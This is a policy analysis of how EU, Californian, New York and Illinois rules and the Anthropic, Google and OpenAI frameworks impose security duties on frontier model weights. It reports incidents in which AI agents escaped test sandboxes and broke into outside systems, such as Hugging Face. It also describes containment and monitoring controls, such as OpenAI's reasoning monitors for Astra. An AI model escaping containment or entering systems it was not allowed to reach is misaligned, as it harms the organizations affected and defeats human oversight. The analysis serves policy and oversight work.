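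An official reading a combined report could see at once that one weak login system exposes five models. That connection is easier to miss across five separate reports filed months apart and perhaps read by different people. However, the company chooses whether to combine reports, and even a combined report is due only when a model goes on sale.

The rules on updates also focus on the model. A company must send a new report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market, but it can skip this for a model whose capabilities, tendencies and tools have not changed. It could therefore halve its security team without having to send a six-monthly update. It would have to update the report only if the cut materially undermined its argument that the model's risks are acceptable, and the company makes that judgment first.

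Each signatory must adopt a company-wide Safety and Security Framework that takes into account all the models it is developing, selling or using. It must reassess the framework at least once a year after launching a model, and sooner if it has reason to think its security measures have become materially less effective. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy. Commitment 8 also requires the company to assign responsibility for systemic risks at every level, up to the board.

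But the framework needs only a "high-level description" of the measures, while the detailed account goes into each Model Report. It would be more sensible to put one detailed account of the company's security in the framework and refer to it in each Model Report. The rule on referring to earlier submissions seems to let companies do this already.

### When the duty ends

Under Commitment 6, the duty to protect a model lasts until the company publishes its weights for download or securely deletes them. A company that withdraws a model from sale must therefore keep protecting the stored weights or securely delete them. In the earlier example of a model that spends four months in training, one in testing, 12 on sale and 24 in storage, the duty would cover all 41 months.

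However, the commitment exempts any model that is less capable than a publicly downloadable one. This makes sense, since nobody needs to steal weights when better ones are free. But the duty to protect a model can end very early, as soon as a better one is released for download.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that the best downloadable models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If the model in the example is the best in the world when it launches at the end of month 5, a downloadable model would overtake it around the end of month 9. The code's security duty would then cover the first nine of the 41 months, and the exemption would apply for the remaining 32, including eight in which the model is still on sale.

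A leading company would still have a duty most of the time. If it launches a frontier model in January, April, July and October, the January model becomes exempt in May, but the April model is covered until August and the July model until November. If it launches only in January and July, no model on sale is covered in May and June. By then, though, the July model is nearly finished and probably already better than anything people can download, so the company still has a model to protect. The measures in parts 4.1 and 4.5 would then continue without a break, and the older models would benefit too, though file-level measures for those models, such as a registry of copies, could lapse.

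When a company six months behind the frontier finishes a model, a better one is already available for download, so the code requires no security for the company's model. If the four-month estimate is right and companies apply the exemption literally, Commitment 6 binds only developers within about four months of the frontier. That may well be fewer than the 5 to 15 companies the chairs had in mind.

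Commitment 6 does not specify how to compare capabilities, which leaves some difficult cases open. Elsewhere, the code requires a company that wants to treat a new model as no riskier than an older one to show that the new model scores no higher on any relevant benchmark, apart from negligible differences. Commitment 6 has no such test, so a company might call its model inferior to a downloadable rival because it is worse at most tasks, even if it is better at designing pathogens. A stricter reading would require the model to be inferior in every capability that matters for systemic risk. That reading fits the code better, because the drafters wanted companies to interpret every measure in light of its purpose. But it would also make the four-month figure less useful, since the lag in biology or hacking may be longer or shorter than the average.

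The exemption also depends on other companies' decisions. A rival that publishes a very strong model could free several developers from the duty at once, but the duty could last for years if open developers stop publishing their best work. A security team that needs up to a year to install new controls can't plan for either possibility.

### The first requests for information

The code had little enforcement behind it in its first year. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), since August 2, 2026 the Commission has been able to request documents, access models, require companies to fix problems, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million for inadequately protecting one model, because the maximum is based on the whole company's turnover.

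Fortune (2026) reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. The code's chairs had wanted the Office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organization Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising these models by 2030. Fortune also reported that the Commission reserves the right to interview AI companies' staff during investigations. Interviews could be particularly useful for questions about vetting and access, which testing a model would not answer.

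The Office sent its first formal requests for information in August, but sources disagree about the date. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. The later date can't be right, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on August 26 that the requests had gone out that week. August 24 was the Monday of that week, and Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, was well placed to know.

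Protection against theft was one of the main subjects of the requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that the EU wanted to be sure developers had good cybersecurity and physical protection for their models and could prevent people or AI from stealing them. The requests also covered outside testing and how companies monitor their models after launch. A separate set of requests, about copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies.

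The letters were titled "Simple request for information". Euractiv reports that companies are legally obliged to provide what the Commission formally requests, but that the Commission must send a further request before it can fine them for not answering. Virkkunen did not name the recipients at first, but on October 9 she told the German news agency dpa that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026).

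By November the companies had replied, and the AI Office was studying their answers. On November 6 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about cases in which their AI agents had escaped from test environments, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Office asked how many there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe. Virkkunen said that companies had been reporting incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She thought the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

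### Does the Act reach a model that escapes from a test?

After OpenAI's escaped agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its Claude models had entered other organizations' systems. Both companies told the Commission before the incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

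On October 14, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that legal experts disputed whether the Act covers these cases. It linked the information requests directly to the July incidents, but the October reports were probably about the August letters. The subjects Virkkunen listed that day, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), match those in the August letters, and the incident questions she described in Lisbon went out only in November.

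The experts base their argument on an exclusion in the Act. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* explains that the Act generally does not cover research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but does cover testing under real-world conditions. A model in an internal cybersecurity test has not reached the market, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic intended to test on someone else's servers.

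A Commission official answered that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The official thought this had happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* calls this reading of the Act broad and says it could lead to the first court fights between the Commission and the companies.

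The code requires sandboxes to prevent escapes. If the official is right that the Act applies only after a model has escaped, the Commission can't enforce this requirement while the sandbox is still intact, when enforcement would do the most good.

The dispute also matters for theft, because a spy could copy a checkpoint during training, before the model is on the market. On the experts' reading, the company's failure to protect that checkpoint might fall outside the Act. The commitment in the code to secure the whole lifecycle would then be voluntary before launch, because the code can't extend the Act, and the fines come from the Act.

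The text of the law gives the European Commission some support, because some duties apply before a model is launched. The Commission points out that providers must notify it once they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. It would be strange to require early notice of a model and leave its security unregulated until launch. But notifying the Commission is a much smaller duty than vetting staff and building sandboxes, and a court might decide that lawmakers wanted only the smaller duty to start early.

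The Commission might be able to avoid the question by relying on models already on sale. One of the models that escaped at OpenAI was a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails. Samwald and colleagues generally treat versions with few or no safeguards as part of the same model, so if GPT-5.6 Sol was on the European market in July, OpenAI had duties for the escaped version too. This argument would not cover the more capable unreleased model that escaped with it.

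A company's test environments may also share networks, administrators and login systems with the servers that hold the weights of its commercial models. An agent that can break out of a sandbox to the internet might be able to reach those servers too. The AI Office could therefore ask about the sandbox as part of the protection of models already on sale, without having to prove that the Act covers the test. For the same reason, it could ask how the company vets the engineers who maintain both systems. The argument would be weaker against a company that ran its tests on completely separate machines.

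## How have other laws and bills attached security duties to particular models?

American legislators have mostly tied weight security to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. That figure appears in a bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, in a federal export rule that lasted four months, and in laws that California, New York and Illinois have since passed. The texts differ much more in what they require of a company once one of its models exceeds the threshold.

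### Permits and export licenses

The strictest proposals would require developers to get permission for their models. In 2024 the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, published model legislation under which a federal agency would have issued permits for the most dangerous AI models. Such an agency could refuse a permit to a developer with poor security before training produced any weights to steal, but it would examine only the models that needed a permit.

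An early version of California's SB 1047 required a developer to decide, before training a covered model, whether it could make a "positive safety determination" about that model, according to the legislative database LegiPlex. This was close to a permit that the company issued to itself. The legislature dropped this step before passing the bill.

The clearest licensing proposal in Congress is still the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of September 2026, which would require authorization for the company and separate approval for each model. No bill introduced since then appears to go as far. At the state level, the late-October entries in the law firm Sidley's (2026) legislation tracker include a Pennsylvania law on deceptive advertising and a bill on online gambling, neither of which concerns licensing developers.

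In January 2025 the Commerce Department published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which extended export controls to the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A company would have needed a license to send such weights abroad, with exceptions for trusted companies from the US and allied countries. The rule also set security conditions for the places where transferred weights would be stored.

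A security condition on a storage site also protects everything else stored there. But the rule applied to exports, so if a developer trained a model in Texas and kept every copy there, the rule gave it no reason to improve its security. The developer would have broken no law if a spy had copied the weights and taken them abroad, though the spy would presumably have violated export law.

In May 2025, two days before most companies had to start complying, the department announced that it would rescind the rule. As a result, nobody found out how well the storage conditions worked or whether officials could check them.

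### The state texts compared

The four main state texts, one vetoed and three enacted, have these security provisions:

| | Trigger | Assets protected | Insiders named? | When the security duty begins and ends | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | A model that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train, or an expensive fine-tune of one | That model and the derivatives the developer controls | No | Begins before training; no stated end | Up to 10% of the model's computing cost, then up to 30%; damages and court orders |
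| California SB 53 (signed 2025) | A developer that has trained, or started training, a model above 10^26 operations and had revenue over $500 million the year before | "Unreleased model weights" | Yes, as "internal" parties | Begins when the developer meets both tests; ends if revenue falls below the limit | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as SB 53, but only for models with a link to New York | Same | Same | Same, from January 1, 2027 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
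| Illinois SB 315 | Same as SB 53 | Same | Same | Same, from January 1, 2028 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |

The information on Illinois penalties comes from a summary by Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three enacted laws as following one regulatory template. Their security clauses are nearly identical in wording.

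State senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, a year apart. SB 1047 itself set a security standard and attached it to each model, while SB 53 puts the duty on the company but lets the company write the standard.

### SB 1047 and the day before training

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have barred developers from starting to train a covered model until they had "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections". The protections would have had to prevent unauthorized access, misuse and unsafe modification, and suit the model's risks. The bill mentioned "advanced persistent threats", meaning adversaries with great expertise and resources who combine hacking, physical intrusion and deception. That description seems to fit a state intelligence agency, the kind of attacker RAND's SL4 is meant to stop. A court might therefore have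 expected a company training a very dangerous model to have far more than basic security.

The bill named no security level, so what counted as "reasonable" would have been open to argument. Developers had to consider guidance from NIST and others, which could have brought RAND-style controls into the standard. A court could also have compared a developer's protocol with those of companies with similarly powerful models when deciding whether it had taken reasonable care. That comparison helps when one company lags behind the others, but it gives every company an excuse if they are all lax.

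The early start is the bill's best feature. In the earlier example of a model whose weights exist for 41 months, the last 24 in storage, the company would have needed its defenses in place before the first month. The duty had no stated end and covered whatever the developer controlled, so it presumably continued for all 41 months. But the company's annual statement of compliance to the attorney general, signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior, was due only while the model was in commercial or public use. During the two years in storage, no executive would have had to sign a statement about the model, although an annual outside audit would probably have continued.

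SB 1047 was less careful about variants. It protected "covered model derivatives", which included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and copies that the developer had fine-tuned at a cost of more than $10 million. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, $10 million buys 10^25 operations, and removing a model's refusals takes far fewer. Read literally, the list left out a variant whose refusals had been removed cheaply, which is one of the worst things a company could lose. A court could have avoided that result by treating the variant as the covered model itself, since its weights also took more than 10^26 operations to produce.

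SB 1047 did not mention insiders, but the "administrative" protections it required would normally include access rules and probably some staff screening. The bill also required senior personnel to ensure that employees and contractors "working on a covered model" followed the company's safety and security protocol. That wording might not have covered staff who run company-wide systems such as the login service.

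How far the duty spread through the company would have depended on how the company chose to meet it. The bill would have allowed the company either to improve its shared login system or to move the covered model into an enclave and leave everything else alone. The bill did not cover algorithmic insights, or supercomputer designs like those Linwei Ding took from Google.

The attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training computing for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones. If that computing cost $100 million, the maximum would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. Tying the penalty to training cost makes sense if expensive models are also the ones most worth stealing.

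However, the penalty applied only if the violation caused death, injury, damage to property or theft of property, or created an imminent threat to public safety. Weights are arguably property, so stealing them might have been enough. But if an auditor had found that dozens of former contractors could still log in, and nobody had yet used those logins, the state might only have been able to ask a judge to order a fix. Such an order may be more useful than a penalty anyway, since it comes before a theft.

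The bill's reporting rule was better. A developer had 72 hours to tell the attorney general about the theft, escape or inadvertent release of weights, or about unauthorized access to them. The duty applied if the incident demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, such as a mass-casualty attack, even if no one had been hurt.

According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), Governor Gavin Newsom convened experts to draft a policy framework for frontier models after he vetoed SB 1047. Their recommendations informed the bill he signed a year later.

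### SB 53 and the promise a company writes for itself

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they approach ten subjects. The seventh is cybersecurity practices for protecting "unreleased model weights" from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

Unlike SB 1047, that wording explicitly covers "internal" parties, meaning insiders, although the law doesn't use that word. It also explicitly covers "modification", so it applies to sabotage as well as theft, such as an employee tampering with a model so that it misbehaves later. But the clause doesn't mention vetting, training or monitoring staff, or set a standard for how well the practices must work, so a company might satisfy it with two sentences about encryption and access reviews.

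SB 53 requires a developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, so a company that promises in its framework to rescreen its engineers every 18 months, and then doesn't, has broken the law. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for the violation without showing that anyone stole anything. In that respect, SB 53 is easier to enforce than SB 1047.

SB 53 is also the clearest example of a model triggering a duty on the whole company. A company becomes a frontier developer when it trains, or starts to train, one model using more than 10^26 operations. If it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, it needs one framework for all its frontier models, with no separate security promise for each release.

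This avoids several of the problems with a condition on one model. Withdrawing the model doesn't end the duty, as in the intermediate statute that Ball and Ramakrishnan describe. The company has to keep protecting the weights of retired frontier models as it promised, because those weights remain unreleased, and the same is true of models it uses only internally. The law counts the revenue of affiliates, which makes it harder to hide a developer inside a small subsidiary. It also counts the computing a developer adds later by fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so a company can't stay below the threshold by stopping the first stage of training early.

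The revenue test leaves a large gap, though. A lab could raise $5 billion from investors in 2026, sell nothing, and train one of the world's best models in 2027. As a frontier developer, it would have to publish some basic facts about the model at release and report serious incidents. But it wouldn't need a framework and would have no security duty under SB 53, even though its model would be just as attractive to a thief. The spending test that Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed would cover this lab before it finished training.

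SB 53 also does not define "unreleased". If the word refers to the weights, as it does in the EU code, then a model that customers use over the internet is still covered, because the company has never released its weights. But SB 53 requires developers to publish each frontier model's "release date", which plainly means the day customers get access. A company could therefore argue that the weights of a model on sale are no longer unreleased. The legislature could have ruled this out with a one-line definition. The company's reading would remove protection from the models thieves are most likely to have heard of, and a court seems unlikely to accept it.

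A third problem is that the company chooses what to promise. Suppose one developer commits to RAND's SL3, with its insider threat program and tested access controls, and another promises "industry-standard measures". The more careful company would be the easier target in court, because it can break its promise in dozens of ways and the other can hardly break its promise at all. Public embarrassment may push companies toward stronger promises, since customers and journalists can compare the documents, but the law lets companies redact details to protect their cybersecurity.

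Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, made a related complaint while Congress was discussing a national standard. Its *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) contrasts SB 53 with New York's RAISE Act as the legislature first passed it. That version required reasonable cybersecurity protections outright, which the group said would give the public recourse against companies that failed to provide them. The group also wanted federal agencies to be able to set minimum standards. Its criticism of SB 53 is fair on security, because a law that requires a company to keep its promises can still let it promise very little.

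The maximum penalty, $1 million per violation, is also small for the companies involved. It is 0.2 percent of $500 million, the lowest revenue at which the duty applies. The law doesn't explain how to count violations, so ten engineers who missed their rescreening could count as ten violations or one.

SB 53 is weakest on theft itself. A company must report unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft, only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign agency stole the weights to study the model, nobody would be injured, at least at first, so California officials would probably not learn of the theft, even if the company knew about it. If somebody later used the stolen model to hurt people, the company would have 15 days to report after discovering the harm.

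Employee reports may fill part of the gap. SB 53 protects "covered employees" who report dangers or violations to the attorney general or to their superiors. It also requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and to share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. But it covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. That probably includes security staff who guard the weights, but it may not include a researcher who notices that anyone in the company can read its shared code, although other California whistleblower law could still protect her. Some of the OpenAI staff who raised security concerns before 2026 might have been in the same position as that researcher.

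### What New York and Illinois added

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports. The amendment moved the law much closer to California's. The original version required companies to report compromised or leaked weights if there was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*. The final version uses California's condition about death or injury instead, so companies will have to report fewer thefts than under the original. They must report within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

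The framework clause in New York Legislature's *A. 9449* requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles weight security, while California requires only a description of how the developer approaches the subject. A framework that covers weight security in two sentences about encryption would therefore be harder to defend in New York.

The law applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. It clearly covers a chatbot that New Yorkers use, but apparently not an unreleased variant that a company trains and stores in another state and that nobody in New York runs. So although the duty falls on the company, its coverage still depends on where each model is built and used.

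New York also bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The developer must renew the statement at least every two years and help pay for the office that administers the law. The requirement's resemblance to a license for the firm is mostly superficial, because the statement covers the company's names, addresses, contacts and major owners but not its security. The office has no stated power to refuse a complete filing because the company's defenses are bad. Under New York Legislature's *S. 8828*, a company that doesn't file owes $1,000 a day.

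The filing's list of owners could matter for security. A privately held developer must list everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it or did in the past five years. RAND includes investor vetting in SL4, because a foreign state can gain access through an investor. New York will get the names, but no one has to vet the owners. For a publicly traded company, the threshold is 50 percent, so the list will often be empty.

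The office that receives these filings is part of the state's Department of Financial Services, which has regulated banks' cybersecurity for almost a decade. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) suggests that the department may seek a similar leading role in AI. However, its powers under the RAISE Act are limited. It can write rules to implement the law and consider additional reporting or publication requirements, such as making developers send it their frameworks. It could probably demand a fuller account of how a company vets its staff, but it probably could not order better vetting, because the act contains no security standard for such a rule to implement.

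Illinois also requires an annual audit, under SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe the audit as the main step beyond California and New York. The bill met little opposition, passing the state House by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but the final law does not require them.

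The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers to file a disclosure statement from January 1, 2027, but its framework and audit duties start a year later. The delay may matter little for the framework, since California already requires the same companies to have one. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer can't tie payment to the result. The developer must let the auditor see whatever is reasonably necessary, but can insist that the auditor read sensitive files on its premises and take no notes. This restriction is sensible, because an auditor with copies of a company's security plans would be another target for thieves.

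The auditor must report on whether the company substantially complied and on its internal controls. This makes the model-trigger design more useful, because one annual audit can cover the login system, the staff checks and the enclave together, whichever model they protect. The audit has the same weakness as SB 53, however. If the company promised little about insiders, the auditor has little to check it against, although the auditor can still criticize weak controls.

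Illinois officials may not see the most useful audit findings. SB 1047 would have given California's attorney general the unredacted audit report on request. In Illinois, the developer sends the state a redacted copy, and even if the state makes a special request, it gets access "with redactions", which the developer may make to protect its cybersecurity. A company would likely redact a finding that an old contractor account could open the weight store. It must describe in general terms what it removed and why. The act also exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from public disclosure, so legislators apparently expected officials to see some of them.

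The law firm Akerman loosely compares the Illinois law to federal securities regulation, in which the government requires disclosure and leaves the public to judge. Disclosure has limits as a security rule, however. An investor who reads a bad prospectus can decline to invest, but the theft of a company's weights may harm people who never used its products or read its framework.

Federal action could also weaken all three state laws. A Trump executive order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, and Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the California and New York laws could be targets. Two members of Congress from different parties have also circulated a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the draft would require large frontier developers to hire independent auditors, and Virginia has ordered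 a study of a similar system. The federal government would license the auditors but, as the firm describes the draft, would not require developers to get a license.

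## How do developers' own frameworks tie company security to a model's capabilities?

The laws in California, New York and Illinois leave each company to write its own security promises. The largest developers were already doing so. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December.

In most of these frameworks, the company defines capability thresholds in advance, which describe dangerous abilities a model might have, such as helping a science undergraduate make a biological weapon. The company tests its models for these abilities, and if a model has one, the company must reach a stated level of security before going further. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with published policies and includes capability thresholds among the policies' common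 elements.

A threshold is a condition that a company sets on its own model. Unlike the cutoff of 10^26 operations in the state laws, it depends on what the model can do, regardless of how much computing went into it.

### Three companies, three scales

The current texts are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers the models of Google DeepMind, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025. Their main security provisions are:

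| Company | Threshold | Security it calls for | Attackers and insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help with known chemical or biological weapons for people with basic technical training | ASL-3, Anthropic's own standard, or better | Mainly small teams and opportunistic thieves; ASL-3 excluded sophisticated and state-compromised insiders |
| Anthropic | Replacing scarce experts in the design of new chemical or biological weapons | At least ASL-3; roughly SL4 recommended for the whole industry | Well-resourced groups, under the recommendation |
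| Anthropic | Automating AI research, or dramatically speeding it up | Security research and central logging; roughly SL4 recommended for the whole industry | Leading states and all insiders, including the chief executive, under the recommendation |
| Google | Severe misuse: weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation | "Security Level 2+" | Well-resourced non-state outsiders, and insiders |
| Google | AI progress substantially faster because of the model | SL3 | Those in RAND's SL3, including insiders |
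| Google | Automating the work of any Google AI research team | SL4, if the whole field adopts it | Those in RAND's SL4 |
| OpenAI | "High" capability | Safeguards before deployment | Depends on the safeguards chosen |
| OpenAI | "Critical" capability | Safeguards during development as well | Depends on the safeguards chosen |

Anthropic's entries are split because the company separates what it will do from what it thinks all developers should do. In 2025 it described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safety and security measures, but it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic now argues that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. It recommends SL4 for the two higher thresholds but says it can't commit to following its industry-wide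 recommendations unilaterally.

The gap between what Anthropic recommends and what it plans to do is especially wide on insiders. Once AI can automate AI research, Anthropic thinks a developer should be able to show that even a malicious employee with the highest level of access could do little to cause a catastrophe. The restrictions would have to apply to the chief executive and the most privileged engineers. At that threshold, Anthropic itself plans to gather logs of all critical AI development in one place and have AI search them for worrying behavior by people and AI systems. These logs would help catch insiders, but they would not stop an executive from overruling the person who reads them. Anthropic also promises ambitious research into defending against the best-resourced attackers.

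Anthropic would consider the research threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It would also consider the threshold crossed if the rate of AI progress doubled, plausibly because of automation. In Anthropic's example, the baseline is a year in which computing and better methods together make AI training nine times more effective. Doubling that rate would fit two years' progress into one, making training 81 times (9 × 9) more effective.

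Google uses RAND's level numbers but adopts only the goals behind them, not RAND's lists of measures. When Google promises SL3, it is therefore promising to stop certain attackers, and an auditor could not check that promise against RAND's numbered controls without Google's agreement. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* reports that the April update raised the standard for misuse to Level 2+. RAND left insiders out of SL2, but Google adds measures that may include a dedicated insider risk team, background checks for staff with sensitive access, and round-the-clock incident response. Google neither excludes sophisticated insiders from Level 2+ nor promises to stop them.

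Google says it stops at Level 2+ for weapons because the people who would gain most from a model with weapons capabilities have few or moderate resources and are unlikely to be as capable of stealing it as RAND's third class of attacker. This overlooks that a capable criminal group could steal the weights and sell them to somebody less capable.

Google can also accept a lower level than the one it recommends. It may judge its security adequate if other developers protect similar models at the same level, or release the weights openly if it thinks the benefits outweigh the risks. If three rivals protected equally dangerous models at SL2, Google could argue that SL2 was enough for its own model.

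OpenAI relies more on case-by-case judgment. A group of company leaders recommends the level and type of safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. According to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, High capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement triggers security controls, but OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical capability. That omission mattered in August 2026, when OpenAI had a model that might have reached Critical capability.

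### How Anthropic activated ASL-3

Anthropic's earlier policy required it to apply the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. The security half of the standard was meant to protect the model's weights from attackers such as criminal groups and corporate spies, but not from the most sophisticated state attacks.

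Anthropic activated ASL-3 as a precaution when it launched Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025. It had not established that the model crossed the capability threshold for that standard, but said it could no longer rule this out, as it had done for every earlier model.

Anthropic began preparing for ASL-3 before the model that would require it existed. In October 2024 it published a non-binding list of the security measures it planned, many of which were already in place. Of the list's 17 headings, 13 do not mention weights. Under those 13, Anthropic planned to allow only approved software on every employee's computer, buy hardware from vetted manufacturers, scan software from outside suppliers and sweep its premises for surveillance devices. It also planned an insider threat program and several clearance levels for access to sensitive information, including training techniques. Most of this work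 would protect every Anthropic model.

On May 14, 2025, eight days before activating ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed which insiders the standard covered. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new footnote excluded sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders as two separate groups. ASL-3 therefore no longer covered an employee with no special skills whom a foreign government had bribed, or a highly skilled engineer stealing for a competitor with no government involved.

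Anthropic called this a minor revision, and nobody outside the company had to approve it. Anthropic may have been correcting a footnote that committed it to more than it had intended, and few companies can stop an insider who has a state's help. But the change made the standard easier to meet just before Anthropic had to meet it. Seven months after publishing its plans, the company may have found protection against insiders the hardest part to finish.

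The 2026 policy promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections, which presumably still don't cover skilled insiders. Its industry-wide recommendation for the same threshold mentions precautions against "opportunistic theft", such as central control of outside applications and software updates. Skilled insiders become a central concern only at the research threshold.

Other parts of the new policy deal with the company as a whole. Instead of a report for each launch, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. Anthropic must describe its security measures and report noteworthy changes, so a cut to the security team could appear in a report even if no model had changed. The policy still allows such a cut if Anthropic reports it.

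These promises are voluntary, and Anthropic handles its duties under California's SB 53 in separate compliance documents. Breaking a promise in the Responsible Scaling Policy therefore probably doesn't violate SB 53 unless a compliance document repeats that promise. OpenAI similarly wrote a separate document for legal requirements, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has its own chapter on security.

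### OpenAI stops some of the work on Astra

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of test results and expert assessments. A model meets the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

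OpenAI introduced stricter controls for Astra and paused only the internal activities that did not yet meet them, so a team whose test environment already complied could presumably continue. The controls included isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, stronger encryption and protection for the weights, and more monitoring. OpenAI also set up monitoring of Astra's written reasoning during training, testing and other agentic work. Signs of risk would trigger an alert to security staff, who could interrupt the model.

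Here, a threshold slowed a company down before a product launch. A rule that applied only at release would have let OpenAI continue the same internal work. OpenAI also applied the new controls to "higher-capability models" generally, so they would protect the next model too.

However, the published measures were mostly meant to contain the model. Encryption and weight protection also make theft harder, but OpenAI did not specify which attackers the controls had to stop, and it listed no new staff vetting.

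Eleven days later, OpenAI had extended its response well beyond Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes this to the evidence about Astra and to the July break-in at Hugging Face. The break-in did not involve Astra, and no threshold had predicted it. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI was tightening sandboxes, network access and permissions across its research systems. It had also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and was preparing another version of its framework.

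### The weights come first

A company can test a model only after at least partly training it, so OpenAI already had weights worth stealing by the night it reached its conclusion about Astra. Pausing work on a model reduces the number of people and programs that handle its weights, but the weights remain in storage.

Google carries out its full capability assessment before a model's first external deployment, when the weights are usually close to final. The threshold that calls for SL3 is met even later, once a model "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has substantially accelerated as a result. By then, Google's researchers would have been using the model for some time. Anthropic's equivalent threshold also counts an expected doubling of progress, so the company can act sooner.

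Vetting staff and securing buildings take much longer than running a round of tests. If a developer finishes a better model every three months and starts work on SL3 on the day a model crosses the threshold, it will finish two to four more models during the six to twelve months that RAND allows for the controls. Each of those models will probably be at least as dangerous to lose as the one that crossed the threshold.

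Google sets "alert thresholds" below its main capability thresholds to warn it that a model may cross a main threshold before the next full assessment. It also says it may apply safeguards early. But if the next assessment is only a few months away, the warning may give Google less time than it needs to put the SL3 controls in place.

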